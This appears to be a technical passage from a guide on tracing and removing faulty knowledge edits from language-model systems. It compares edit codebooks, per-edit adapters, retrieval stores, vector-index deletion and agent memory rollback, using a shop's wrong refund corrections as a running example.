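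Yuan and colleagues point out that removing entries also can't reveal which of two copies the model read. The substitution test might show this if the staff change one copy to "75 days" and the other to "80 days". But the entries would then contradict each other, and the model might handle them differently from two that agree.

### Scoring many passages at once

An exact Shapley score requires testing every combination of passages, or 1,024 combinations for ten passages. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) limits testing to ten samples per passage, or 100 in this example. Because retrieved documents often overlap, it also leaves out a step of the usual approximation that assumes passages contribute independently.

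Many current methods build on ContextCite (2024), which removes random sets of passages and fits a simple formula to the changes in the model's output. It needs many model runs per answer and tends to split credit between copies of a passage. When Yuan and colleagues applied it to documents with duplicates, the main passage received about a third of the score that a passage without copies would get.

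MaxShapley avoids repeated runs of the answering model. Patel and colleagues designed it to help search companies pay the websites behind their AI-written answers. A language model breaks the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. For any set of sources, only the best rating for a point counts, which makes exact Shapley scores easy to calculate. Suppose edits 417 and 430 support "60 days" with ratings of 1.0 and 0.8. They share the first 0.8 equally, and edit 417 gets the remaining 0.2, so their scores are 0.6 and 0.4.

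Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on questions with six possible sources each. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from two documents, its top-ranked sources scored 0.88 out of 1 for overlap with those chosen by human annotators. MaxShapley used 5.4 per cent of the tokens that a full Shapley calculation needed.

MaxShapley is efficient, but it has a serious limitation for tracing because it measures whether a source supports the answer, not whether the answer would change without that source. If the base model could already produce the answer without the edits, an unused entry that agreed with the answer would get a high score. The shop could use MaxShapley to choose which entries to test first, but it would still have to disable them and rerun the question.

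Methods that do remove passages also have trouble with facts the model already knows. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite and three later methods before and after training models on some of the relevant facts, and the rankings of passages changed considerably. They also adapted the methods to judge whether that training had included each passage's information, and the best result was 52 per cent correct, compared with 50 for guessing. An edit's score could therefore fall after the shop adopts a newer base model that has learned the same fact, even though the edit is as relevant as before.

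Abbas and colleagues had more success comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages. On average, this ranked an answer from memory above one from the passages 79 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for leave-one-out. They still judged it too inaccurate to act on, because it mostly detected what the model had memorised, which often differed from what it used to answer. The shop doesn't need this inference for a disputed answer, because it controls the store and can run the substitution directly.

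### Answers that take several lookups

Some questions need more than one stored fact. Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return headphones bought in the holiday sale. A system like MeLLo, which breaks questions into parts, might first look up which policy covers sale items and then that policy's time limit. If the first lookup wrongly leads to the exchange policy, the second can correctly retrieve "45 days" and the final answer will still be wrong. If the staff traced only the second lookup, they would find a correction that has nothing wrong with it.

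Each step therefore needs its own record of the subquestion, the model's draft answer, the retrieved entry, the model's decision on whether the answer and entry conflicted, and the result it passed on. The staff can then disable an entry at one step while keeping the earlier results fixed, to see what that entry did there. They should also rerun the whole question, because a different result at the first step may change the next subquestion.

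Shapley scores can be ambiguous here. If an answer requires a chain of two entries, each entry scores 0.5, and so does each of two duplicates. But removing either entry in the chain changes the answer, while the staff have to remove both duplicates to change it. In Trinh and colleagues' terms, each entry in the chain is necessary but not sufficient, and each duplicate is sufficient but not necessary. The staff should therefore keep the results for each combination they test as well as the final scores.

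Tracing may also have to continue past the entry to the evidence behind it, because AI agents often store summaries or conclusions in memory and later use them as facts. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the evidence for each memory and distinguishing direct observations from extracted facts, inferences and revisions. Few systems seem to do this well. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found 88 works on auditing how agents use what they have stored, and considers most of them shallow. It concludes that without a record of where each memory came from, one can only guess which memory led to an action.

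### Edits that should have fired

Sometimes the right correction is in the store but the customer doesn't get it. Suppose the staff have replaced the faulty refund entries with a new one that says "30 days" and has a radius of 0.5. A customer words the question unusually, and its activation is 0.52 from the key, so the new entry doesn't fire and the customer is told "14 days". If the log records only the entries that fire, it will show nothing for this question. The staff may conclude that they never made the correction and store it again.

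Recording the nearest few entries for every query, with their distances and radii, would reveal the near miss. More than one entry is needed because in GRACE a closer exchange entry can stop the refund entry from being used, even when the question is within the refund entry's radius. In SERAC, the equivalent would be a score of 0.48 when 0.5 is required. In a store that retrieves five passages, it would be the passage ranked sixth.

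To confirm that the lookup was at fault, the staff can reverse the earlier test and force the entry to fire. If the answer becomes "30 days", the entry works and the lookup missed it. If the answer is still wrong, making the entry fire more often won't help. In a text store, the entry may already have been in the prompt and the model may not have followed it, so there would be no near miss to find.

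A near miss also doesn't prove that the entry should have fired, since an unrelated question can land just outside a radius too. To test iReVa without such a barrier, Zhu and colleagues removed the function that suppresses weak matches, including its margin, from the version with additional training. Accuracy on rephrased questions rose only from 76.38 to 78.52 per cent, which suggests that most of the failures had another cause, such as a match with the wrong pair. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 26.47 to 2.87 per cent. The shop should therefore test any wider radius on questions that the correction isn't meant to affect.

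## Deleting one edit from a codebook or a set of adapters

The shop's staff have traced the wrong refund period to corrections 417 and 430. Correction 430 repeats the mistake for another wording. They want to remove both and leave the other 998 unchanged. How hard this is depends on whether storing the two corrections changed anything outside their own entries.

### One entry for each edit

SoLA, by Luo and colleagues, gives each edit its own frozen adapter, so the staff would only have to delete the keys that lead to the two adapters. The system would then compare a refund question with the nearest remaining key. If that key was farther away than the fixed limit of 0.01, no adapter would switch on and the base model would answer "14 days". The other corrections would work as before, because a query uses only one adapter. The staff could reverse the deletion by putting the keys back, since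 the adapters would still exist.

Someone deleting an edit could still miss one of its keys. If the edit was made with five wordings of a question, it has five keys, and deleting only four would leave the model answering "60 days" to the fifth wording.

Deleting an edit from a GRACE codebook is just as simple if the edit landed far from all the others. The staff delete its row, and the base model answers because no other key is close enough to fire. The number of entries doesn't show how often edits landed that far apart. The hallucination test had nearly one entry per edit, but almost every edit had a different answer, so any two that landed close together caused a split and kept separate entries.

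### What a split leaves behind

This example uses round numbers to show the effect of a split. A new codebook has a starting radius of 1.0, the value Hartvigsen and colleagues used for the court documents and the hallucination task. Edit A gives customers 45 days to exchange an item. Its key is at 0 on a line, with a radius of 1.0.

Edit B, which contains the wrong refund period, is added at a distance of 1.6 from the existing entry. This is less than the sum of the two radii (1.0 + 1.0) and the answers differ, so GRACE sets both radii to half the distance, 0.8. The staff later discover the mistake and delete B's row.

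Now a customer asks about exchanges in words that put the question at −0.9, on the opposite side of A from B and 0.9 from A's key. A's radius is still 0.8, so the question falls outside it and the customer gets the base model's answer. If nobody had ever made edit B, the question would have fallen inside A's radius and the customer would have been told "45 days", so the deletion isn't clean.

The question was never near B's entry, so a staff member who tested the deletion with refund questions would miss the damage, which affects exchange questions between 0.8 and 1.0 from A's key. Some real questions probably fall in that band, since larger starting radii caught more rephrasings in Hartvigsen and colleagues' tests.

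A split can also leave an entry too wide. If an earlier conflict had cut A's radius to 0.5, a new edit with a different answer at a distance of 1.4 from A would raise that radius to 0.7. Deleting the new edit would leave the radius at 0.7, so A's answer would still be used for questions at a distance of 0.6, which should go to the base model.

### An edit with no entry of its own

The codebook again starts with only edit A. The answer in edit C is also 45 days, this time for exchanging an item bought in a sale. C's prompt is a distance of 1.5 from A's key and the answers match, so GRACE raises A's radius from 1.0 to 2.0 instead of creating a new entry.

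The shop then learns that the limit for sale items is 20 days and wants to remove C, but C has no row of its own to delete. Deleting A's row would remove C, but it would also remove the correct answer about ordinary exchanges. If A were the wrong edit and C the right one, deleting the row would again remove both. Zhu and colleagues give expansion as one reason why withdrawing an edit from GRACE may fail.

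How far the radius grows depends on the software. The published rule adds the starting radius each time, but public code for GRACE has a setting called "coverage" that makes the radius equal to the distance between the key and the new prompt. With that setting, C would raise A's radius to 1.5. A question 1.8 from A's key would get "45 days" under the published rule and the base model's answer under "coverage". Another setting moves A's key halfway towards the new prompt, so undoing C would require restoring the old key as well.

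The same code also continues training A's value on C's prompt, so shrinking the radius back to 1.0 would leave A with a slightly different value than before. The staff need a copy of the whole earlier entry, not just its radius.

The code can even split two entries that give the same answer. It compares answers by averaging the numbers that stand for their tokens, and the average includes a filler number for every token of the prompt. If two prompts differ in length, their answers can therefore appear to conflict even if both should be "45 days". Staff can't rely on the published rule to predict what an edit did, so they should check the log.

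### Restoring radii or replaying the log

If the log contains the old radii, the obvious repair after deleting B is to set A's radius back to 1.0. This works if nothing else has happened since. Suppose, though, that the customer at −0.9 complained while B was still in force, and the staff stored "45 days" for that wording as edit D. The answers match, so GRACE raised A's radius from 0.8 to 1.8. The staff now have several ways to remove B, which give A different radii:

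| Method | A's radius |
|---|---|
| Delete B's row | 1.8 |
| Delete B's row and restore A's logged radius | 1.0 |
| Replay A and D | 2.0 |
| Replay A and D, skipping any edit that is no longer needed | 1.0 |

Without B, the customer at −0.9 would have been told "45 days" from the start, and nobody would have made edit D. A's entry should therefore have a radius of 1.0. A replay that applies D anyway widens that entry, and questions about other subjects might then get "45 days". Since GRACE edits only wrong answers, a replay has to check whether the model's answer to each prompt is wrong before applying the edit.

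Restoring the logged radius also gives 1.0 here, but only because of where D's prompt happens to be. If it had been at −1.2, D would have needed the wider radius. Restoring 1.0 would then have undone D along with B, while replay would have kept D.

Restoration can also leave the wrong radius on an entry that B never changed. Suppose a conflicting edit about gift cards arrived at −1.9 instead of D, while A's radius was 0.8. Because 1.9 is greater than 0.8 + 1.0, GRACE added an entry with a radius of 1.0 and left A alone. Without B, A's radius would have been 1.0, and the two edits would have been close enough for GRACE to split the distance between them, giving each a radius of 0.95. Restoring A's radius to 1.0 therefore leaves both entries slightly too wide, even though the gift-card edit's record contains no reference to A or B.

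The staff can tell when restoration is safe if the log also records which entry was nearest to each edit when the edit was made. If no later edit had A or B as its nearest entry, B's presence can't have affected how GRACE stored those edits. Otherwise, the staff should replay.

Even a careful replay can't recover edits that the staff would have made if B had never existed. Suppose customers have 60 days to claim missing loyalty points, and B, the wrong refund entry, happened to answer questions about this too. Those answers were right, so nobody complained and the log contains no correction. Once the staff remove B, the base model may answer "14 days". The staff could look for such cases by rerunning past questions that B answered and checking the new answers against the shop's policies.

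### How long a replay takes

Hartvigsen and colleagues report an average of 0.13 seconds per edit on the hallucination task, excluding any preprocessing. At that speed, replaying all 1,392 edits would take about three minutes. If the shop saves a snapshot after every 100 edits, it can load the snapshot taken after edit 400 and replay the 598 later edits it wants to keep, which would take 78 seconds.

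The reported time of 0.13 seconds per edit seems too short. Hartvigsen and colleagues train each value for 100 steps, which would leave 1.3 milliseconds per step on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If 0.13 seconds is the time for one step, an edit takes 13 seconds and the shop's replay takes a little over two hours. According to the guide to EasyEdit, an edit takes around five seconds, so the replay would take 50 minutes. At any of these speeds, the shop could run the replay overnight and switch off the faulty entry in the meantime.

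Training values takes most of the time, and the shop can avoid nearly all of it. A GRACE key is the edited layer's input activation, and the codebook changes only that layer's output, so the other entries can't affect a key. They don't affect the training of a new value either. The staff can therefore reuse the logged keys and values. They would run each prompt through the model to check that its edit is still necessary, then recalculate only the radii. They would have to train a value only if an edit that had no entry now needed one, or if the removed edit had altered an existing value. Reusing values also avoids the small differences that retraining from new random numbers would introduce.

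### How researchers have tested removal

Hartvigsen and colleagues write that GRACE edits "can easily be undone without impacting the model". Their next experiment tracks which questions match which keys, but it doesn't remove any keys. Undoing an edit doesn't affect the base model, whose weights never change, but it can affect other edits, as the split example shows.

Luo and colleagues demonstrated edit removal in SoLA with five questions from zsRE. One question asked for the date of the 1905 Tsetserleg earthquake. The base model answered 20 February, and the edited model gave the correct date, 9 July. After the researchers deleted the edit's key, the model went back to 20 February. Three other deletions also restored the base model's answers. The researchers kept the key for the fifth question, about who acted in the film *Blow Dry*, and the model still gave the edited answer, Alan Rickman.

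All five results were as intended, but four deletions are too few to estimate how often deletion fails, and one retained edit is little evidence of the effect on hundreds of others. The table also includes no rephrased questions, which could reveal a key that the deletion missed. SoLA's design is a better reason than this test to expect clean deletion, because no edit alters another edit's key or adapter.

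Zhu and colleagues' withdrawal test of iReVa was much larger, with 10,000 edits. Switching off an edit's pairs changed the answer to its question in 98.02 per cent of cases. Because a changed answer can still differ from the original model's, they also checked for a match, and found one in 93.03 per cent of cases.

About 7 per cent of the answers therefore did not return to the original. Only 2 per cent of all answers stayed the same, so at least 5 per cent must have changed to something that was neither the edited answer nor the original.

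This may not mean that the removals left traces. When one pair is off, the next best match can take over, as it would in a model that had never received the withdrawn edit. To distinguish this from a real residual effect, Zhu and colleagues needed to compare each result with a model containing all the other edits, not with the original model. They also asked only the question belonging to the withdrawn edit, so the test doesn't show whether the remaining edits still worked.

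iReVa's basic version should pass the stricter comparison, because it builds each pair from the original model without reference to the others. The optional training is less clean. Earlier pairs are frozen during that training but can still contribute to the output, so a new pair may learn to work alongside an old one. Removing the old pair would leave the new one with an adjustment it no longer needed. The withdrawal figures appear to be for the version without training.

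### Which method was first

By 2023, Hartvigsen and colleagues had described undoing edits as an advantage of GRACE. EasyEdit added a rollback command for GRACE in March 2024, but its guide doesn't explain whether the command also restores the radii of neighbouring entries. Luo and colleagues' paper, dated March 2026, describes SoLA as the first method, to their knowledge, to make edits reversible, but the earlier work on GRACE doesn't support this.

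Zhu and colleagues published their withdrawal test in 2025 and called it a first attempt too. They say the test can't be applied to any other editing method because other methods' parameters are untraceable. This claim is also too strong, since one could switch off a GRACE entry in the same way and measure the result, even if some edits shared the entry.

SoLA has a better claim to offering more reliable rollback than GRACE, which matters more to the shop than which method came first. Its frozen keys and adapters avoid the splits and expansions that make rollback unreliable in GRACE, and Luo and colleagues showed the deletion working on a few examples.

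### When edits share parameters

Deletion becomes much harder when several edits train the same parameters. For example, training on a first edit might raise a parameter from 0 to 0.3. If a second edit requires a value of 0.5, training adds another 0.2. Subtracting the first edit's 0.3 then leaves the parameter at 0.2, and the second edit may stop working. Without the first edit, training on the second would have added the full 0.5. A log of every change to the parameter wouldn't help, because the size of the second change depended on the first.

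MELO has this problem in its adapters, since edits in the same cluster can train the same adapter, and deleting that adapter removes all of them. Its lookup has a similar problem, because an edit can move a cluster's centre, and deleting the edit doesn't move the centre back. ELDER, another adapter method, scores a shared set of adapters for each query and combines the highest-scoring ones, so an edit may be spread over several adapters that other edits also use. Luo and colleagues say that the lookup in both methods makes rollback and deletion difficult, though they didn't test this.

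In a side memory, the staff may be able to stop an edit from taking effect without removing it. If they deleted MEMOIR's stored pattern for edit 417, a refund question would be less likely to switch on the columns that the edit changed. But those columns would still contain the change, and any other edit that used them would switch it on too. Setting the columns back to zero would damage those other edits.

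WISE has no separate pattern to delete for each edit, and once it has merged its groups of edits, nobody can subtract one edit from the result. If the shop had kept each group's parameters from before the merge, it could retrain only the group that contained edit number 417, without it, and merge again. Otherwise, it would have to rebuild the side memory from the log. REPAIR, a related method, also merges separately trained updates, so removing an edit from it also means going back to a point before the merge.

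### Separate adapters that take less space

Keeping every edit separate takes a lot of storage. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LadderEdit*, measured how much space 10,000 edits to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model would need:

| Method | Storage | Are edits separate? |
|---|---|---|
| One full adapter per edit | 100.93 GB | Yes |
| LadderEdit | 19.44 GB | Yes |
| MEMOIR | 0.14 GB | No |
| ELDER | 0.08 GB | No |

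LadderEdit saves space by compressing each adapter after training it. An adapter's rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer's output. These adapters start at rank 8. LadderEdit estimates the lowest rank that will work and tests the compressed adapter on the edited prompt, some rephrasings and some unrelated questions. If the adapter fails, LadderEdit tries the next rank up. In one run of 1,000 edits, 79.4 per cent needed only rank 1 and 16.1 per cent needed rank 2.

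After 2,000 zsRE edits, LadderEdit averaged 0.94 across reliability, generality and locality, and MEMOIR averaged 0.70. But the comparison favours LadderEdit, because Yu and colleagues gave it the right adapter for each test question, while MEMOIR had to find the right columns itself. When LadderEdit had to look up its adapters in a run of 1,000 edits, its average fell from 0.95 to between 0.88 and 0.92, depending on the lookup. This was still well above MEMOIR's 0.76 for the same number of edits.

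Deleting an edit from LadderEdit should be as simple as in SoLA, but none of the experiments in the main paper tests this. The closest evidence comes from a comparison with stores that save space by discarding whole edits. Yu and colleagues kept only 91 of 512 zsRE edits. Those 91 still scored 0.93 to 0.94, about the same as when the store held everything, which suggests that separate adapters can keep working after most of the others are removed. Here too, the researchers supplied the right adapter for each question, so the test couldn't reveal lookup errors. They were also measuring the effect of losing edits, and didn't check whether the model returned to the base model's answers on the questions whose edits were discarded.

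Deleting an edit from LadderEdit may not undo all of its effects, because the published algorithm compresses some existing edits further when a new one takes the store over its memory budget. Suppose number 417 pushed the shop's store over the limit and LadderEdit reduced the exchange correction from rank 3 to rank 2. Deleting number 417 would free the space but wouldn't restore the detail the exchange correction had lost. As with a split in GRACE, the remaining effect would be in a different entry from the one the staff deleted.

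The shop could prevent this by archiving the full adapters. At about 10 megabytes each, 1,000 adapters would take 10 gigabytes, and they could stay on an ordinary disk because the running system would use only the compressed versions. After deleting number 417, the staff could compress the affected adapters again from the originals. For safety-critical systems, Yu and colleagues recommend logging individual edits and periodically checking against the full adapters, and those checks would require the same archive.

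## Deleting one edit from a text store or an agent's memory

In a plain list of sentences, the staff can remove numbers 417 and 430 by deleting two lines. But most text stores do more than keep a list. A typical one imports documents, cuts them into short passages called chunks, turns each chunk into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and saves finished answers for reuse. An AI agent's memory also contains summaries and facts that the model wrote itself. After somebody deletes the entry for number 417, "60 days" could survive in any of these places:

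| Where it survives | How to find it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate or reworded entries | Search for "60 days" and for text with a similar meaning | Delete each confirmed copy |
| Overlapping chunks | List every chunk from the same document | Correct the document and cut it up again |
| Summaries, and links such as "refund → 60 days" | Follow the recorded sources of each one | Delete them and rebuild from what is left |
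| The vector index, which the system searches for embeddings | Look up the entry's identifier | Delete the vector and rebuild the index |
| Saved prompts and answers | List those saved since the edit took effect on 3 March | Clear them |
| Conversation history | Search conversations since 3 March | Start afresh, or replay without the edit |
| The source document | Check the entry's record | Correct or remove it before the next import |

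### Copies and source documents

Number 417 may have other reworded copies besides number 430. The staff have to read each search result before deleting it, so they don't also delete the valid correction about faulty items.

Chunks usually overlap by a sentence or two so that a passage isn't cut off from its context. If the refund rule falls in the overlap, two chunks contain it, and deleting one leaves the rule in the other.

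The source document is easy to forget. If the email that led to number 417 is in a folder that the system imports every night, "60 days" will be back the next morning under a new identifier. The staff should delete the email first or, if they have to keep it, give the import program a list of passages to exclude.

A store with no copies of a deleted fact may still imply it. Suppose one entry gives customers 45 days to exchange an item, and another gives them 15 days longer for refunds than for exchanges. Neither contains "60 days", but a model could add the two numbers. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 456 invented secrets in long conversations. They deleted the messages that stated each secret and left the ones that only hinted at it. With a store of individual messages, assistants using their own search then answered 57 to 60 per cent of questions about the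 secrets. The same models answered 96 to 99 per cent when given all the surviving hints.

Zhang and colleagues then had a model choose ten more messages to delete out of twenty that the search had found. Across five kinds of memory, 39 to 76 per cent of the secrets could still be worked out, although deleting the right five messages or fewer would have protected any one of them. Many of the important hints were not among the twenty candidates. In a smaller test, widening the search left fewer secrets recoverable than deleting all twenty did, so the shop's staff should look well beyond the top results. But the researchers planted eight hints for every secret, and an ordinary correction probably has fewer.

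### Summaries and facts that the model wrote

*AfterDeleteBench*, by Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), makes almost exactly the comparison that defines a clean deletion. For each of 200 fictional users, one agent received a private code, stored it and included it in a summary, and the original record was then deleted. A matching agent never received the code. When asked for the code, the first agent gave it correctly in 68 per cent of cases and the second never did. In a further test with 200 other users and unfamiliar kinds of code, the rates were 64 per cent and zero.

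When Saleh and colleagues also removed every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records, recovery fell to zero. They had a complete list of each summary's sources, which few real systems keep. Their summaries were also word-for-word copies of the records, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a fact survives when a model writes the summary.

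In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations. A seven-billion-parameter model wrote summaries and facts from each session, copying 60 of the secrets exactly into at least one summary or fact. The researchers then deleted the original messages, searched everything left on the disk, and recovered some information about 70 of the 71 secrets. Encrypting each message separately and destroying its key made the original unreadable, but 67 secrets still leaked through what the model had written.

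To find every derived memory, Ameur and colleagues record everything in the model's prompt each time it writes a memory, and count all of it as a source of that memory. Forgetting a message then also removes every memory that descends from it. With this rule, none of the 71 secrets leaked. When only the three most similar items counted as sources, the topics of 13 secrets were still revealed.

The broad rule removes a lot of innocent material. If a memory draws on f messages and the operator deletes a random fraction p of all messages, the chance that the memory survives is about

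(1 − p)^f

The shop is deleting two of 1,000 corrections, so p is 0.002. A summary that draws on 100 corrections has an 82 per cent chance of surviving, and one that draws on four has a 99 per cent chance. In Ameur and colleagues' experiment, the average memory drew on about 180 messages, because the model also read earlier summaries. Deleting 1 per cent of the messages removed 73 per cent of the memories. When the model wrote from four messages at a time, the same deletion removed 3.8 per cent of them.

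The loss can be reversed if the original messages still exist. Deleting 1 per cent of them halved the agent's score for answer quality, from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100. Rewriting the affected summaries took 19 minutes on one graphics processor and brought the score back to 27.9. The agent that wrote each summary from four messages scored 31.8 even before any deletion. The shop therefore has two reasons to keep its summaries short.

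There are other ways to deal with a summary besides rebuilding it. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) compares several and finds that, for summaries, deleting only the original record was no better than doing nothing. Rewriting the summary, deleting it, or replacing it with a note that something had been removed each reduced recovery of the deleted information to zero.

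A memory system may also keep a copy on purpose. Ameur and colleagues asked mem0, a widely used memory program, to delete everything it had stored about three secrets. Afterwards, no active memory mentioned the secrets, but all three were still in mem0's files, partly because it writes the text of each deleted memory into a history table. Anyone deleting private data would have to clear that table too.

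### Saved answers and open conversations

Many systems save the answers to common questions. If "How long do I have to ask for a refund?" is one of them, customers will still get "60 days" after the deletion, because the system returns the saved answer without looking anything up. The safest course is to clear every answer saved since number 417 took effect, and the system can generate them again.

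A conversation already under way is harder to correct. If the assistant told a customer "60 days" ten minutes ago, the model still reads that sentence before each reply. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, list the other places where a long-running agent keeps information: compressed summaries, plans it has not yet carried out, and a cache of the model's calculations on earlier text. In their tests, deleting the item from memory did not reduce leakage at all. Instructions to forget the item failed whenever they probed for it.

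Replay from the state just before the item entered did work. Yao and colleagues couldn't distinguish the result from a full reset, and replay required up to nine times less recomputation. The shop probably doesn't need replay for short customer chats, which it can end and restart, but an agent halfway through a long task might need it.

### What happens inside a vector index

A system can find the entries closest to a question by comparing the question's embedding with every entry's. Deleting an entry is then trivial, but searching millions of entries this way is slow. Large stores therefore use an approximate index, often a graph called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). Each entry has links to a limited number of nearby entries. A search starts at a fixed entry and follows links to entries closer to the question, keeping a short list of the best candidates so far.

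Suppose the only link to number 203, the correct entry about exchanges, comes from number 417. If the staff remove number 417 and its links, number 203 will still be in the store, but no search will reach it. A customer who asks about exchanges will get the base model's answer.

Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025), in *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, distinguish three ways to delete an entry:

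- Logical deletion marks number 417 as deleted. Searches still pass through it on the way to other entries, but they leave it out of the results.
- Physical deletion removes the entry and all links to and from it.
- Rebuilding makes a new graph from the remaining entries.

Graph indexes usually use logical deletion because marking an entry as deleted is almost instant, while finding every link that points to it is hard. Each entry lists only its outgoing links. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *MERIT* that finding the incoming ones would require scanning the whole graph or storing each link twice.

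However, marked entries build up and take places on the short list that live entries could have had, so a search may finish before it reaches the right one. After a logical deletion, number 417 never appears in the results, but it can still keep the search from finding another correction.

In Yamashita and colleagues' tests, logical deletion, which only marks entries as deleted, was the fastest method but gave the worst search results after repeated updates. Rebuilding gave the best. In *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025), marking entries found about 5 to 10 percentage points more of the true nearest neighbours than the paper's proposed method, but searches were much slower. The difference may come from how each version filters its results. Yamashita and colleagues drop marked entries only after the search has finished, so a request for ten entries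 can return fewer.

Reusing the space of marked entries causes a different problem by leaving some entries unreachable. Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, repeatedly deleted 5 per cent of an index and put the same entries back. After about 3,000 rounds, between 3 and 4 per cent of the entries had no links leading to them, and searches found about 3 per cent fewer of the right results. A more thorough search setting couldn't find the unlinked entries, because searches reach entries by following links.

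Removing entries immediately only works if the index also repairs the links around them. In *FreshDiskANN*, Singh, Subramanya and colleagues (2021) first tried cutting the deleted entries' links, then joining each deleted entry's neighbours to one another. Search quality fell steadily over 20 rounds in both cases, which they traced to the graphs becoming too sparse. Their own method first marks entries for deletion. Once the marked entries make up 1 to 10 per cent of the index, it joins their neighbours in one batch and keeps more of the links than earlier methods did. With this method, search quality stayed stable over 50 rounds.

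Wu and colleagues' method, MERIT, makes the repair at the moment of deletion:

1. It marks the entry so that no search can return it.
2. It runs a short search nearby to find entries that link to the deleted one.
3. It connects these to the deleted entry's other neighbours, with a few spare links so that searches have more than one route.
4. It raises the deleted entry's version number. Every link carries the version number of its target, so any old link that the repair missed no longer matches and searches ignore it.

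They compared MERIT's repair with Wolverine, an earlier method, by deleting half of an index of a million images:

| | Entries that a search can reach | Share of the ten nearest found |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 99.2% | – |
| After deletion with Wolverine | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| After deletion with MERIT's repair | 97.9% | 97.2% |

With only 1,000 corrections, the shop can avoid the problem by comparing each question with every entry. If its software requires a graph, the shop can rebuild it after each deletion. Singh and colleagues estimate that a good HNSW index of 100 million entries takes up to two hours to build on a 48-core machine. At that rate, 1,000 entries would take less than a second.

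A logical deletion also leaves the embedding on the disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 entries with the normal delete command of ChromaDB, a popular vector database, and found all 500 vectors still in its index file. This matters if a deleted entry was private, because software can partly reconstruct a text from its embedding. Old backups contain the same vectors.

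### What answers the question afterwards

After every copy of entries 417 and 430 is deleted, the system answers the refund question from the next-nearest entry or with the base model. In a store like SERAC, the exchange correction might score 0.55, just above the threshold, and the customer would be told "45 days". In a store that puts five passages into the prompt, the passage that ranked sixth moves into the top five.

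*Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) measured this shift in ChromaDB. In 53 of 54 cases, deleting a record changed the overall meaning of the retrieved passages more than a comparison from the same topic did. The paper treats the shift as a failure to erase the record completely, but a store that had never held the record would have used the sixth passage too. The staff should still check the passage that moved up, because it could be wrong for this question.

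Deleting an edit may also bring back an older one. Suppose the base model tells customers the phone line closes at 5 p.m. Correction 150 changed this to 6 p.m., and correction 600 later changed it to 8 p.m. If the store overwrote correction 150 and the staff now undo correction 600, the model will tell customers 5 p.m. again. If the store kept correction 150 but hid it, the staff can make it active again, and the model will tell customers 6 p.m.

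"6 p.m." is the correct result under the definition of a clean deletion, because number 150 would still be in force if nobody had made number 600. A store that overwrites old entries can't produce this result without a log or a snapshot. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that keeps every version of a memory, marks the active one with a movable tag, and hides the rest from ordinary searches.

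However, the shop may not want the clean result. If number 600 was a typing error, the staff should restore number 150. If both corrections gave extended hours for a winter season that has ended, they should remove both and return to the original answer. The stored sentences would be identical in the two cases, so the software can't make this choice. An undo command should show the staff both answers and let them choose. If the phone line now closes at 7 p.m., neither answer is right and they need a new correction.

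### Going back to an earlier version of the whole memory

ChronoMem, by Su and colleagues, lets a user undo changes to an agent's memory by describing an earlier state in ordinary words. At each write, it saves a snapshot and a short description of what changed. A manager at the shop could type "go back to before the holiday returns email".

ChronoMem searches the descriptions twice, once by keyword and once by meaning. It gives each version a score of 1/(k + rank) in each search, where k is commonly 60, and adds the two scores. With k = 60, a version that ranks second in both searches scores 0.0323, slightly more than the 0.0320 of one that ranks first and fourth. Another model then reranks the leading versions, and ChronoMem restores the top-ranked one and deletes all later versions from the history.

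Su and colleagues tested whether an agent that has seen later information can behave as if it had not. The agent took in an entire series of conversations or updates, then received a request to go back to an earlier point and answer questions or write a summary using only what it would have known then. The material came from two existing benchmarks: LoCoMo, which has long conversations spread over many sessions, and MemoryAgentBench, which feeds an agent information in stages.

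They compared ChronoMem with three simpler approaches. One gave the model the request but left its memory unchanged. Another put the full history in the prompt and told the model to ignore the later part. The third retrieved relevant passages without restoring anything. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with scores out of 100 (the summary scores for LoCoMo measure shared words):

| Method | LoCoMo answers | MemoryAgentBench answers | LoCoMo summaries | MemoryAgentBench summaries |
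|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 2.3 | 0.8 | 10 | 2 |
| Full history | 19.3 | 21.3 | 17 | 8 |
| Retrieval only | 28.9 | 35.5 | 21 | 3 |
| ChronoMem | 36.1 | 53.8 | 25 | 13 |

ChronoMem also came first on every task with the two other models tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Restoring the memory works better than asking a model to disregard what it has read, at least for models of this size.

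Choosing the right version was much less reliable. On LoCoMo, ChronoMem's first choice was exactly right for 20.5 per cent of requests and within two versions for 31.2 per cent. On MemoryAgentBench, the results table gives 33.4 per cent for exact matches, while the text gives 39.4. Su and colleagues attribute the near misses to neighbouring versions having similar descriptions. Another cause may be that a request to undo edit 417 will resemble the description of version 417, although the version to restore is 416.

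Most of the LoCoMo answers therefore came from the wrong version. Su and colleagues didn't run the same questions with the right version supplied, so it's unclear how much better the answers would have been. They also don't report how many answers contained later information. ChronoMem also accepts an exact version number. The shop should use that, because its log shows which edit came just before number 417.

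ChronoMem restores only the agent's memory. It can't recall an email the agent has sent or reverse a refund it has issued. If the memory has a separate search index, ChronoMem updates that index after restoring the memory but doesn't guarantee that the update succeeds, so the staff should check that "60 days" is gone from the index too.

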